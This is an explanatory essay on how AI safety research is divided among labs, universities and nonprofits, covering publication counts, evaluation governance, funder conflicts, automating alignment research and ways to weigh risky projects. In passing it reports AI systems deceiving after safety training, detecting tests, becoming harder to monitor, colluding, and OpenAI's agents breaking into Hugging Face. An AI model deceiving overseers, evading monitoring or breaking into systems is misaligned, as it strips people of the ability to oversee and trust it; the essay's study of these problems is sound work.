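It is hard for researchers to have both access to the best models and independence from the companies that own them, because those companies decide who may study the models. Lindsey's team could suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested because the team worked for Anthropic, which owned the model. Outside researchers would have needed Anthropic's permission.

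As a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, Zico Kolter had more freedom than company researchers to embarrass the labs. In 2023 he published research on how to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard, according to Carnegie Mellon's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*. No company had much reason to publish such a study of its own product. Kolter has since joined OpenAI's board, so a professor's independence can change.

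The nonprofit Redwood Research developed AI control. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found no control papers from three leading labs and knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly used the idea, by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt and others. They suspected that companies might dislike the publicity of treating their own models as hostile. They also pointed to UK AISI, a government body that develops evaluations and runs them on several companies' models, which no company could credibly do with its rivals' models.

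Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, belongs in the last row. Its launch announcement, *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, describes a staff and structure designed for alignment theory. The organisation is too new for anyone to know whether labs will use its results.

### What labs and universities publish

Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wanted to help other funders avoid paying for work that companies would do anyway. They collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found these by reading the companies' websites and using a program to search a preprint server for papers with relevant words in the title and a first author at one of the three. They assigned each paper to one topic and used a language model to check their choices. They then considered whether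 reputation, regulation or more useful products would lead companies to do more of each kind of work.

| Approach | Papers | Share | Expected effort by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (RLHF and its successors) | 31 | 39% | Stays high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Stays high |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Stays high |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Stays high |
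| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Rises somewhat |
| Safety by design (including agent foundations) | 2 | 3% | Stays low |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% | Rises somewhat |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% | Stays low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Stays low |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Rises somewhat |

The three approaches they expected to stay low have different problems. A company that trains a deceptive model organism may alarm the public and encourage regulation, and evidence that it knew about a danger could count against it in court. When several companies' AI systems cause harm by interacting, it's unclear whom to blame, so no single company has much reason to prevent it. Safety by design means replacing today's methods of building AI with ones that are easier to prove safe, which would take too long for most businesses.

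The forecast for model organisms may have been too pessimistic. Anthropic pioneered them, and Nanda's team at Google DeepMind now recommends testing methods on models with hidden goals.

A lab with a zero in the table may still have been working on the problem. DeepMind, for example, had already built a set of tests for how AI agents cooperate, but the papers did not meet the search rules. Labs may also keep robustness research secret because it would help attackers. But a commenter on *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* points out that labs rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, while many still publish commercially useful safety work. Published papers therefore probably make safety look like a larger share of labs' research than it is.

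Universities could fill the gaps, but there is little sign of it at the main conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety, including 657 on interpretability, 45 on multi-agent safety, 27 on agent foundations and 5 on model organisms. The count excludes workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears, so it surely understates work on agent foundations and model organisms.

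Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organisations that specialise in safety. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Funding another ordinary interpretability paper may therefore add little to what universities would have produced anyway.

Companies and universities both do little research on harm from AI products already in use. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities, using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with topics such as medical use, misinformation or persuasion. None of the few papers on how AI affects people's behaviour covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Strauss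 and colleagues partly blame the companies' commercial incentives. But universities don't have those incentives and their share was only slightly higher, so a lack of data may be just as important. The companies hold the records of how people use their products, while outsiders have to rely on news reports and the few chat logs that become public.

Their figures on influence are less reliable. Corporate papers averaged 78 citations and academic papers 22, but the data left out the main InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations and would have widened the companies' lead.

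### Safety work inside the labs

The best argument for doing safety research in labs is that some problems appear first, or only, in the newest models. Lab researchers can study these models before release, and they know how their colleagues trained them. They also have early access to the best AI assistants. Resolution's founders considered joining a lab and admit that it would have solved their problems with access, security and seeing how models are trained. They also say that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how companies build their largest models. A lab researcher may only have to convince a colleague to get a good idea used.

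But a lab that tests its own model loses money if the model fails. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies could design evaluations that seem rigorous but are easy to pass. Paying an outside firm to run the tests solves only part of the problem, because the company can hire a more lenient firm next time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticised safety frameworks from five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, for sometimes lacking genuinely independent audits.

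Selective publication is harder to detect than an easy test. A lab can run ten experiments and publish the three that make its methods look good, and readers have no way to know about the other seven. Replication by outsiders would help, but it is rare. A pilot study for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) found no independent verification in a sample of alignment papers. The whole field lacks replication, so moving a project out of a lab doesn't automatically fix the problem.

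Resolution's founders had two other reasons for staying outside the labs. They want to be able to speak out loudly if they find that alignment is much harder than people hope ("We might need to yell"). They also think that safety research in labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", mostly experimental ones. A theorist who joins a lab with permission to do something different may still get drawn into urgent work on the next model.

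Labs publish some bad news about their own systems. Anthropic researchers showed that models trained to be deceptive generally stay deceptive after safety training, and Lindsey reported that Claude was becoming harder to monitor. These findings are good reasons not to dismiss lab research, but outsiders can't tell from them what the labs have kept to themselves. It makes sense for labs to do the work that needs their models and that others can check, and for outsiders to do the work most likely to produce bad news for a lab.

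The best institution for an approach can also change as the approach develops. Delaney and colleagues suggested that universities suit interpretability because researchers can improve its techniques on small models and publish the results. But only a company, or someone it gives access, can use those techniques to inspect a model the company is about to release.

### Who should write the tests?

Conflicts of interest matter most in evaluations, because the result may decide whether a company can sell its product. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed a way to decide who should develop each one. They compared four arrangements:

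| Who develops the evaluation | Main advantages | Main disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independent, secure, can use classified information | Expensive, doesn't help other evaluators grow |
| A government institute with hired experts | Adds specialist skills, easy to oversee | Expensive, takes coordination |
| Outside groups with grants | Flexible, several groups can check one another | Less quality control and public accountability |
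| The AI company | Expert and cheap | Conflict of interest, less oversight |

Their method is first to find out who could develop the evaluation, given the skills, money, secret information and model access it requires, and then to choose the most suitable candidate. The choice depends on who would be quickest and who is independent enough for a risk of this size. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, it also depends on whether a public body would notice if the test didn't work.

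Suppose a government wants to know whether a model could help people make biological weapons by explaining public information. One way to find out is an uplift study, in which some people attempt a harmless but related task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Developing the study requires expert biologists, but no classified information, no access to the model's internals and not much money, so many organisations could do it. Independence is important because the possible harm is very large, and one group could easily miss some of the many ways a model might help. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

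But if the test is about detailed instructions for advanced weapons, evaluators would need extensive access to the model and possibly classified information, and Thurnherr and colleagues would have the government institute do the work itself. They based part of their method on *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of how companies are evaluated in nine other industries. Publicly accountable bodies tended to be more involved where the risks were high and the information sensitive, though too much involvement could make the system inefficient.

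The method runs into trouble when the only capable organisation is also the least suitable. Testing whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test may require access to the model's internals. The first step could then leave only the model's developer, which the second step would rule out. But governments can change who has access. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that outsiders work on a company's own servers, or that a public body negotiate access for them. They also warn against leaving everything to government institutes, which could lose their funding.

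### Donors who depend on AI companies

A nonprofit can be independent of a lab's management and still depend on the lab's success for funding. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate, one of them Redwood. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Redwood was therefore investigating a company whose success would increase the money available for work like its own.

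Anthropic has since listed at a record $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). At the listing price, its seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity is worth $112 billion. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. If a safety scandal cut the share price by a tenth, the founders' pledge alone would be worth $11.2 billion less, a drop of more than twice what philanthropists had given to AI safety in total by mid-2026.

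One critical paper is unlikely to do that, and any single nonprofit would receive only a tiny part of the money. A more realistic worry is that donors who admire a company will prefer research the company likes, and that applicants will learn which topics to avoid. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism. Many people who work in AI safety do too, so the donors, the researchers and the people they are supposed to scrutinise may be old friends.

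On the other hand, many of these donors believe that AI is dangerous and would be happy to pay for criticism. Outsiders can judge a nonprofit as they would a lab, by asking whether it could publish the result its funders would least like to read. A nonprofit can do so more easily if it has several funders, or one that has paid several years in advance. Donors can help by selling their shares and letting someone else choose the grants, although many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until next spring.

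Labs also pay for outside research. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a grant programme that UK AISI set up. This is better than OpenAI choosing its own critics, since a public institute stands between the company and the researchers. But the institute also needs OpenAI's cooperation to test the company's models.

### Building an institution for an approach

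If no existing institution suits an approach, a funder can help create one. Alignment theory is a good candidate. Labs tend to put urgent experiments ahead of it. Universities have the mathematicians, but few of these know how companies train large models, and small nonprofits can't afford many engineers.

Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of UK AISI, founded Resolution with colleagues from its alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They want reasons to believe, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will be safe, though they don't expect a complete proof. One aim is to show that, under certain assumptions, a training method would make unsafe behaviour rare if it ran for long enough, and then to bring real training closer to those assumptions.

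They plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which is large for a theory group. Their main reason is that partial successes in different areas may fit together. For example, debate between AI systems is useless as a training method if real training never reaches the safe outcomes that exist in theory, so people who study debate need people who study learning. If separate organisations exchanged ideas only every six months, they might complete very few rounds of exchange before superintelligence arrives. A large organisation can also afford the security that labs may demand before sharing their best models. To keep some of the variety of small teams, they will give each research director substantial control over direction and hiring in one area.

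Coefficient Giving agreed to give Resolution $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. According to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. This staged grant is unusual because its conditions concern growth rather than research results. Meeting them would show that Resolution can recruit and use computing power, but not that its theories are good. In theoretical work, growth may be all a funder can check early on.

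UK AISI lost its chief scientist and other members of its alignment team to Resolution. Resolution's founders acknowledge that they may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers, and they don't plan to train beginners who need a lot of mentoring. Resolution is independent of labs, but it still depends on Coefficient Giving, its only funder so far.

Jacob Tsimerman's institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who develop advanced AI, according to The Logic, a Canadian business publication. This lets mathematicians find out whether they can contribute to AI safety without giving up their jobs. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after first talking to Tsimerman, who won the 2026 Fields Medal in mathematics. The institute is less clearly independent than Resolution, because Tsimerman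 is on leave from the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI.

The British government has tried two other arrangements. UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and its funding later grew to £27 million. If the first 60 grants used all of it, they would average £450,000. The project can support many unrelated ideas and doesn't require anyone to move, but its researchers have less reason to talk to one another than Resolution's do.

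The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical proofs that AI systems meet safety requirements. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists theory teams at universities including Oxford, York, Pisa and Tallinn, along with a few independent researchers. ARIA asked them all to define languages in which people and AI systems can describe the world and state what counts as safe, and wanted the result as a single document of roughly dissertation length. This shared task gives scattered academics a reason to cooperate, but it also ties them to the programme's idea of what will be useful. ARIA now describes the aim as using AI agents to verify critical computer systems and machinery, and several theory projects have closed, including one on the mathematics of learning and AI safety. Labs do little work on safety by design, but the programme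 covers part of it, so a private funder who read only Delaney's table could overestimate how neglected the area is.

### Research to leave to AI systems

Funders now have to consider which research to give to AI systems, as well as which to give to institutions. AI systems are most useful for research that can be split into short tasks, worked on by many agents at once, and checked easily. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* contrasts AI control, where researchers can run many separate experiments, with agent foundations, where they may have to solve one central problem before they can start on the next. Adding a thousand agents to agent foundations won't help much if they all need the same insight before they can continue.

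Checking the results of AI research could go badly wrong. Interpretability researchers once published many explanations that covered perhaps 40% to 60% of a behaviour, but the part that matters for safety may lie in the last 1%. AI agents could produce thousands of such results, all correct, without bringing the field any closer to its goal. The same essay also points out that labs will probably direct most AI labour, so an approach that their staff don't understand may get very little of it.

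So it matters which research AI speeds up first. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most capabilities research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. The forecaster scored five areas of each kind of research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and how much the work depends on new insights. The scores combine the forecaster's judgements with those of three chatbots.

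| Safety research | Score | Capabilities research | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 5.93 | Software that helps models act as agents | 7.35 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Efficiency of training and use | 7.09 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Producing and selecting data | 6.22 |
| Supervising AI on work people can't easily judge | 4.76 | Methods for later training | 6.21 |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Methods for initial training | 5.37 |
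| Average | 5.21 | Average | 6.45 |

Capabilities research scores higher on feedback, averaging 7.5 against 3.4 for safety research. Safety research scores much higher on computing power, because it more often lacks labour than computing power, and AI can supply labour. These two factors have equal weight and nearly cancel out, so most of capabilities research's overall lead comes from smaller factors, including companies' incentives and the danger that a hostile AI would sabotage safety work. The ranking is still fairly robust, since the weight on computing power would have to more than double, from 2.5 to about 5.4, for safety research to come out ahead.

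The inputs are less reliable than the arithmetic. The forecaster spent about a week on the project and asked others to take the conclusions lightly. One commenter argued that capabilities research will slow down once AI can do tasks that take weeks, because developers will need weeks to test each new version. Much alignment research could continue using tasks that take minutes or hours.

Alignment theory got the lowest score of all, but AI has become far better at mathematics. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* cites the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry that AI recently disproved. The system behind such successes worked through a large set of well-defined problems on its own. The organisation's founders took this progress, along with the rapid improvement of coding agents since late 2025, as a sign that AI may now be able to automate alignment research. Theory may therefore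 be easier to automate than the forecast suggests, at least once somebody has stated the problem precisely.

Stating the problem precisely is a large part of alignment theory. Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and no computer can check whether a definition of "safe" is the right one. They plan to have people choose the questions and to test theories with both experiments and proofs, so that each can catch mistakes the other misses.

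Choosing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run also takes judgement, which people acquire through long experience and intensive mentoring. Resolution's founders think that current models have less of this judgement than the best human researchers. Mistakes in work that relies on it can be very hard to catch, so the founders aren't confident that automation will succeed in time, even if the AI systems aren't working against them. Claude Opus 5.5 did match the best human expert at choosing experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, but it got quick results in that test and could correct its course.

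For now, AI systems suit work such as running experiments, searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and proving theorems that people have already stated. People should keep deciding which results matter. Labs can use this labour better than other institutions because they get the newest models first. One forecaster suggests that a lab could spend a month using each new model only for safety research before using it to improve capabilities. Outside groups would benefit only if the lab gave them access to the model.

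### An individual researcher's fit

Researchers can ask many of the same questions about themselves. *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects* lists the tests that Dane Sherburn took from MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors. To judge fit, Sherburn asks whether a mentor could give useful guidance, whether the first feedback would come within a day or a week, and how long it would take to get the necessary models and computing power. He also considers how exciting the project is and how easy it would be to leave.

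The best place to work depends on the researcher. A beginner who needs guidance would do better at a programme like MATS than at Resolution, which isn't looking for people who need much mentoring. MATS is also a serious place to do research, and led 48 of the safety papers in the conference count, more than any other organisation. An engineer who wants to work on the newest models may have to join a lab. A theorist with an unpopular idea may prefer a university, where a tenured professor can pursue it for years without having to persuade a manager.

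Resolution pays far more than most nonprofits and universities but can't match the shares that labs offer. Those shares also give lab researchers a personal stake in the company they may need to criticise. Coefficient Giving thinks many people at frontier labs could do more good by starting their own projects, and its Project Tailwind looks for such founders and funds them.

How easy a new job is to leave matters most to someone who already has a secure one. Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work at Timaeus. Tsimerman calls AI safety the most important issue of our time, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, but he only took leave from his post, so he can go back to geometry if the work doesn't suit him.

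## Combining the criteria: one score, a veto or a portfolio

Someone who has judged an approach on all four criteria still has to turn those judgements into a decision. The obvious way is to combine them into one score. Some funders would first reject any approach that is too dangerous, whatever its score, and others would rather back several approaches than pick one.

### One score

Suppose a university and an AI company are each choosing between three imaginary projects: a theory of how AI systems come to have goals, a new training method, and a set of dangerous-capability evaluations. Both use the same formula:

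value = fit × chance of success × size of success + side benefits − expected harm

Fit is the fraction, from 0 to 1, of a project's promise that the institution could realise. Sizes, benefits and harms are in the same invented unit.

| Project | Chance of success | Size of success | Side benefits | Expected harm | Fit at the university | Fit at the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 5% | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
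| Training method | 60% | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Evaluations | 40% | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The training method scores 1 × 0.6 × 10 + 3 − 4 = 5.0 for the company. The other scores use the same formula, and the last three rows show what happens if the company changes one thing at a time.

| Who is choosing | Theory | Training method | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | **4.8** | 1.4 | 3.3 |
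| Company | 1.3 | **5.0** | 3.7 |
| Company, if the training method's harm is 6 | 1.3 | 3.0 | **3.7** |
| Company, leaving out side benefits | 1.3 | 2.0 | **2.7** |
| Company, refusing any harm above 1 | 1.3 | refused | **3.7** |

The university and the company agree about every project but choose differently because they differ in fit. If fit were 1 everywhere, the three projects would score 4.8, 5.0 and 4.5, nearly a tie. A ranking of approaches that ignores who will do the work could therefore miss most of the difference between them.

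The company's choice is fragile because the training method leads by only 1.3. A slightly more pessimistic view of its harm would put evaluations first, even with no new information about evaluations. So would leaving out side benefits, which a foundation might do on the grounds that customers would pay for them anyway.

None of those changes would affect the university's choice, but it depends heavily on the 5% estimate of theory's chance of success. If the chance is below 3.5%, evaluations come first. Reviewers predict the results of single projects so badly that it's hard to believe anyone can tell a 5% chance from a 3.5% chance.

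Multiplying only the main benefit by fit is also a choice. A university that would struggle to make a training method work would probably also produce fewer of its side benefits and less of its harm. Multiplying everything by fit raises the university's score for the training method from 1.4 to 2.0, because poor fit now also reduces the harm. The ranking stays the same in this example but could change in others.

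Scoring is still useful. In a few minutes, the company learns that it next needs to investigate how much harm the training method would do. It would be a mistake to announce the 5.0 without doing that investigation.

### The case for a veto

An expected harm of 4 could be a certain loss of 4 or a 1% chance of losing 400. The formula treats these as equal, but many people would not, especially if losing 400 means a catastrophe that nobody can recover from.

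*Assessment of AI safety agendas*, a reply to the company AE Studio's list of unusual research ideas, argues that the usual scoring by importance, tractability and neglectedness leaves out uncertainty about whether the effect will be good or bad. One of the ideas was to train AI on signals from people's brains. The reply warns that this risks "wireheading", where a system produces the signal directly instead of what the signal was supposed to measure. It borrows the risk theorist Nassim Taleb's rule that survival requires making many bets while limiting the possible loss from each.

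Taleb's rule rests on how small risks add up across projects. Suppose each of 100 projects looks worthwhile on average but has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of getting through all 100 without a catastrophe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Money lost on one bet can be won back on the next, but 99 successful projects can't make up for an irreversible catastrophe. This is a reason to limit the worst outcome, which a limit on average harm, like the company's, does only roughly. That limit rules out a project certain to do 1.1 units of damage but allows one with a 0.2% chance of doing 400, because its average harm is only 0.8.

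The discussion of the essay also cites a cost-effectiveness model from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Its placeholder figures give a very large project against AI risk a 97.3% chance of having no effect. Any effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, with the bad effect about 30% as large as the good one. On average the project is clearly worth doing, since 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61, and the possible harm removes only about an eighth of the benefit. Yet almost all of the model's risk-averse methods of weighing outcomes make the total negative, presumably because they also shrink the value of unlikely gains, and a good outcome here has a chance of under 2%. The totals mean little because the inputs are placeholders, but a funder can apparently reverse a decision by changing only its attitude to risk.

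Another argument for a veto is that the two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. A false positive is adopting a safety method that then fails badly, and a false negative is passing over one that would have worked. If a false positive can end in extinction and a false negative only wastes an opportunity, it makes sense to accept many false negatives to avoid one false positive. Sometimes we can tell which of two approaches is riskier without any numbers, because one can go wrong in every way the other can and in one further way.

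### The case against

Companies are building powerful AI, so if a funder refuses the method that would have worked, that false negative can end in the same catastrophe as a false positive. The comparison of mistakes relies on passing over a good method being fairly safe, which would be true if nobody built powerful AI in the meantime.

A strict veto would also leave very little to fund, because almost all useful work carries some risk. Critch and Krueger kept risky directions on their list for this reason. Even the theory project has an expected harm of 0.2, so a limit of 0.1 would leave both institutions with no project to choose.

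A veto also makes the other criteria irrelevant once a project exceeds the harm limit. In the example, the company gives up 1.3 units by refusing the training method, a small loss for the protection it gains. But if a success were worth 100 units instead of 10, the method would score 59, and a company with the same limit would still refuse it. A limit also encourages applicants to estimate their project's harm at 0.9 to stay under it, and a funder will find it hard to prove them wrong because they usually know the project best.

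A funder can avoid some of these problems by reserving the veto for a short list of outcomes that nobody could undo, such as publishing a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous. It can reduce other harms by setting conditions. For example, the company might accept the training method but agree to test it on small models first or keep certain details private. If such conditions cut the expected harm from 4 to 2, the method's score rises to 7.0, which is better than accepting it unchanged or refusing it.

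### The unilateralist's curse

A veto prevents harm only if everyone who could do the project applies it. Suppose ten groups could each carry out a harmful project, and each studies it carefully and has only a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So there is about a 65% chance that at least one group goes ahead, even though none of them is reckless. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

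The same thing happens with funding and publication. An applicant whose project worries nine foundations can go to a tenth, which may not know that the others refused or why. If several interpretability teams discover a way to make models much more efficient, it stays secret only until the most optimistic team publishes it.

One remedy is to require agreement. The next table uses the same ten groups and 10% error rate, and adds a good but unusual project whose value each group has only a 30% chance of recognising.

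| Groups that must approve | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |

Asking for a second opinion removes more than half of the danger and loses relatively few good projects. A third opinion reduces the danger further, but together the three reject more than a third of the good projects. Having many independent funders makes it more likely that a strange idea will reach someone who understands it, but also that a dangerous one will reach someone who doesn't see the danger. So it's reasonable for funders to decide independently about work that is merely odd, and jointly about work that could do permanent damage.

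Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem, which is that they block too many safe projects. If any of ten reviewers can block a project, and each has an independent 10% chance of seeing a danger that isn't there, they will block about 65% of the safe projects.

These figures assume that the groups' mistakes are independent. Safety researchers read the same papers and often know one another, so their mistakes probably overlap, which would put the true chance that somebody proceeds below 65%. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance would be 10%, but a second opinion from another group would add no protection because it would have the same blind spots.

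Often the easiest precaution is to ask why nobody else has done the project. It may be a neglected opportunity if others never thought of it, but if several groups considered it and decided against it, a group should suspect its own judgement, even if it can't find the flaw. This check only works when people who decline a project share their reasons, and funders mostly keep theirs private.

### Spreading the money

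The university and the company each had to choose one project, but a field can pursue several, and there are good reasons to.

Diminishing returns alone can justify a portfolio. Suppose progress grows with the logarithm of spending, and interpretability produces three times as much progress as theory from each doubling of its budget. If interpretability already receives $90 million and theory $10 million, the next dollar produces three times as much progress in theory (1/10) as in interpretability (3/90). Extra money is better spent on theory until its budget reaches $30 million. After that, interpretability should receive three dollars for every dollar that goes to theory, so the weaker approach continues to receive funding.

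But this portfolio is for the field as a whole, and individual funders don't necessarily need one. A donor with $1 million in this example should give all of it to theory, because $1 million is too little to change which approach benefits more from extra money. Splitting it three to one "for balance" would copy a division that the rest of the field has already taken too far. A foundation with $200 million can't reason this way, because its own grants would use up theory's advantage. Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's philanthropic money that its portfolio is nearly the same as the field's. Researchers can choose by asking where one more person would help.

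In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) gives a different reason to diversify, which would hold even if returns never diminished. Each approach works only if certain assumptions are true, and safety researchers disagree about these assumptions, which nobody can check yet. She first discusses how similar future AI will be to present systems. If it is similar, experiments on today's models should carry over to some extent. If it isn't, researchers have to derive safety from first principles or design a safer kind of AI. Researchers also disagree about whether developers should state what they want directly or have the system learn it from data, and whether a single unified system is easier to make safe than one built from separate parts that can check each other.

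By this standard, an approach is worth pursuing if it relies on a reasonable assumption that nobody else is covering. Krakovna considered MIRI's controversial research useful because no other group relied on the same combination of assumptions. She also wanted more people to study systems made of separate parts, since hardly anyone was doing so at the time.

The weak point is the word "reasonable". An assumption can be unpopular because people overlooked it or because they examined it and found it implausible, and a funder who pays for every untested assumption will pay for many bad ones. The most capable systems are still neural networks, so a funder who gave equal weight to "similar" and "not similar" in 2017 should probably lean towards "similar" now. Even so, research based on an assumption with a 20% chance of being true can deserve a tenth of the money if it currently gets almost none.

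### Approaches that fail together

A portfolio protects against failure only if its parts fail for different reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether they do. It begins with defence in depth, the engineering practice of having several protections so that one still works when another breaks. If a catastrophe requires ten safeguards to fail at once, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten billion. If they all fail under the same conditions, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

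Judging techniques as a portfolio changes which research looks valuable. Suppose a company already uses a technique that fails 10% of the time. If it adds a second technique that also fails 10% of the time, but fails in 80% of the cases where the first one does, both will fail together 8% of the time. If it instead adds a technique that fails 30% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail together only 3% of the time, even though this technique would lose if each were scored separately.

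Dung and Mai asked which of seven general problems could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Four of the techniques need explaining. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI doing the judging, as in Constitutional AI. Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. Representation engineering finds the patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to a concept such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them. Scientist AI is a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and answers questions without having its own goals.

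In the table, "yes" means that the problem could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Too costly to adopt | Extreme or sudden gains in capabilities | Early deception | AIs colluding | Emergent misalignment | Judging no easier than doing | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
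| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

(Emergent misalignment is a recently discovered effect in which training a model on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many unrelated ways. Bad generalisation means that a model behaves well in training and differently elsewhere.)

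RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation share five problems, so using all three may give little more protection than using one. All three fit easily into the way companies already train models, so a company could adopt them all and describe them as three layers of protection. Bad generalisation could cause every technique except Scientist AI to fail, so Dung and Mai consider bad generalisation one of the field's most pressing research topics.

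Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Early deception could defeat representation engineering, because a deceptive model might learn to hide what it represents, but a successful debate would expose the deception. Most problems that could defeat debate would not affect representation engineering. Only bad generalisation could clearly defeat both. Dung and Mai therefore want much more research on whether debate can be part of ordinary training, and think frontier labs are well placed to do it. They would assign work on Scientist AI to publicly funded projects, since a company that adopted it would probably fall behind its competitors.

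Dung and Mai based the whole table on argument rather than experiment, and they call it exploratory. A "yes" could mean a 2% or a 90% chance of failure, so counting the yeses in a row is a poor way to compare techniques. In their explanation of iterated amplification, Dung and Mai write that AIs working on separate parts of a task might deceive people or collude, but their table lists neither problem for the technique. Adding both would raise its total from two problems to four, and it would no longer look like one of the safest options.

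The first column also differs from the others because a second technique can't make up for the cost of the first. If one technique misses a deceptive model, another may catch it, but each added layer makes the system more expensive, so a company is less likely to pay for seven layers than for two.

The finding about the three cheap techniques is the most convincing because it doesn't depend on the details. All three adjust a trained model according to somebody's judgement of its outputs, so whatever makes those judgements unreliable will affect all of them. A funder could give grants for all three and wrongly believe it had a varied portfolio.

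### Hits-based giving

The theory project in the example fails 95% of the time, and the university still puts it first. Open Philanthropy explicitly adopted this reasoning. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* compared philanthropy to venture capital, where a few enormous successes pay for many failures. He said the foundation was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if a success would be big enough. His examples of past hits included the research behind the Green Revolution, which greatly increased harvests in poor countries, and the development of the contraceptive pill, which a single wealthy donor largely funded.

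AI safety already has a few possible hits. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, points to the mentoring programme MATS. It was a side project of some students in 2019, when the foundation gave it a first grant of $250,000. MATS now trains around 100 people at a time.

Jake Mendel (2025), in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, tells a similar story. The researcher Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing power for one experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to think bigger and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which works on proving that software does what it should, and investors later valued the company highly. The founders say they would probably have been less ambitious without the grant. But investors' valuations measure commercial promise, so this is good evidence of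 a side benefit but weak evidence of lower risk.

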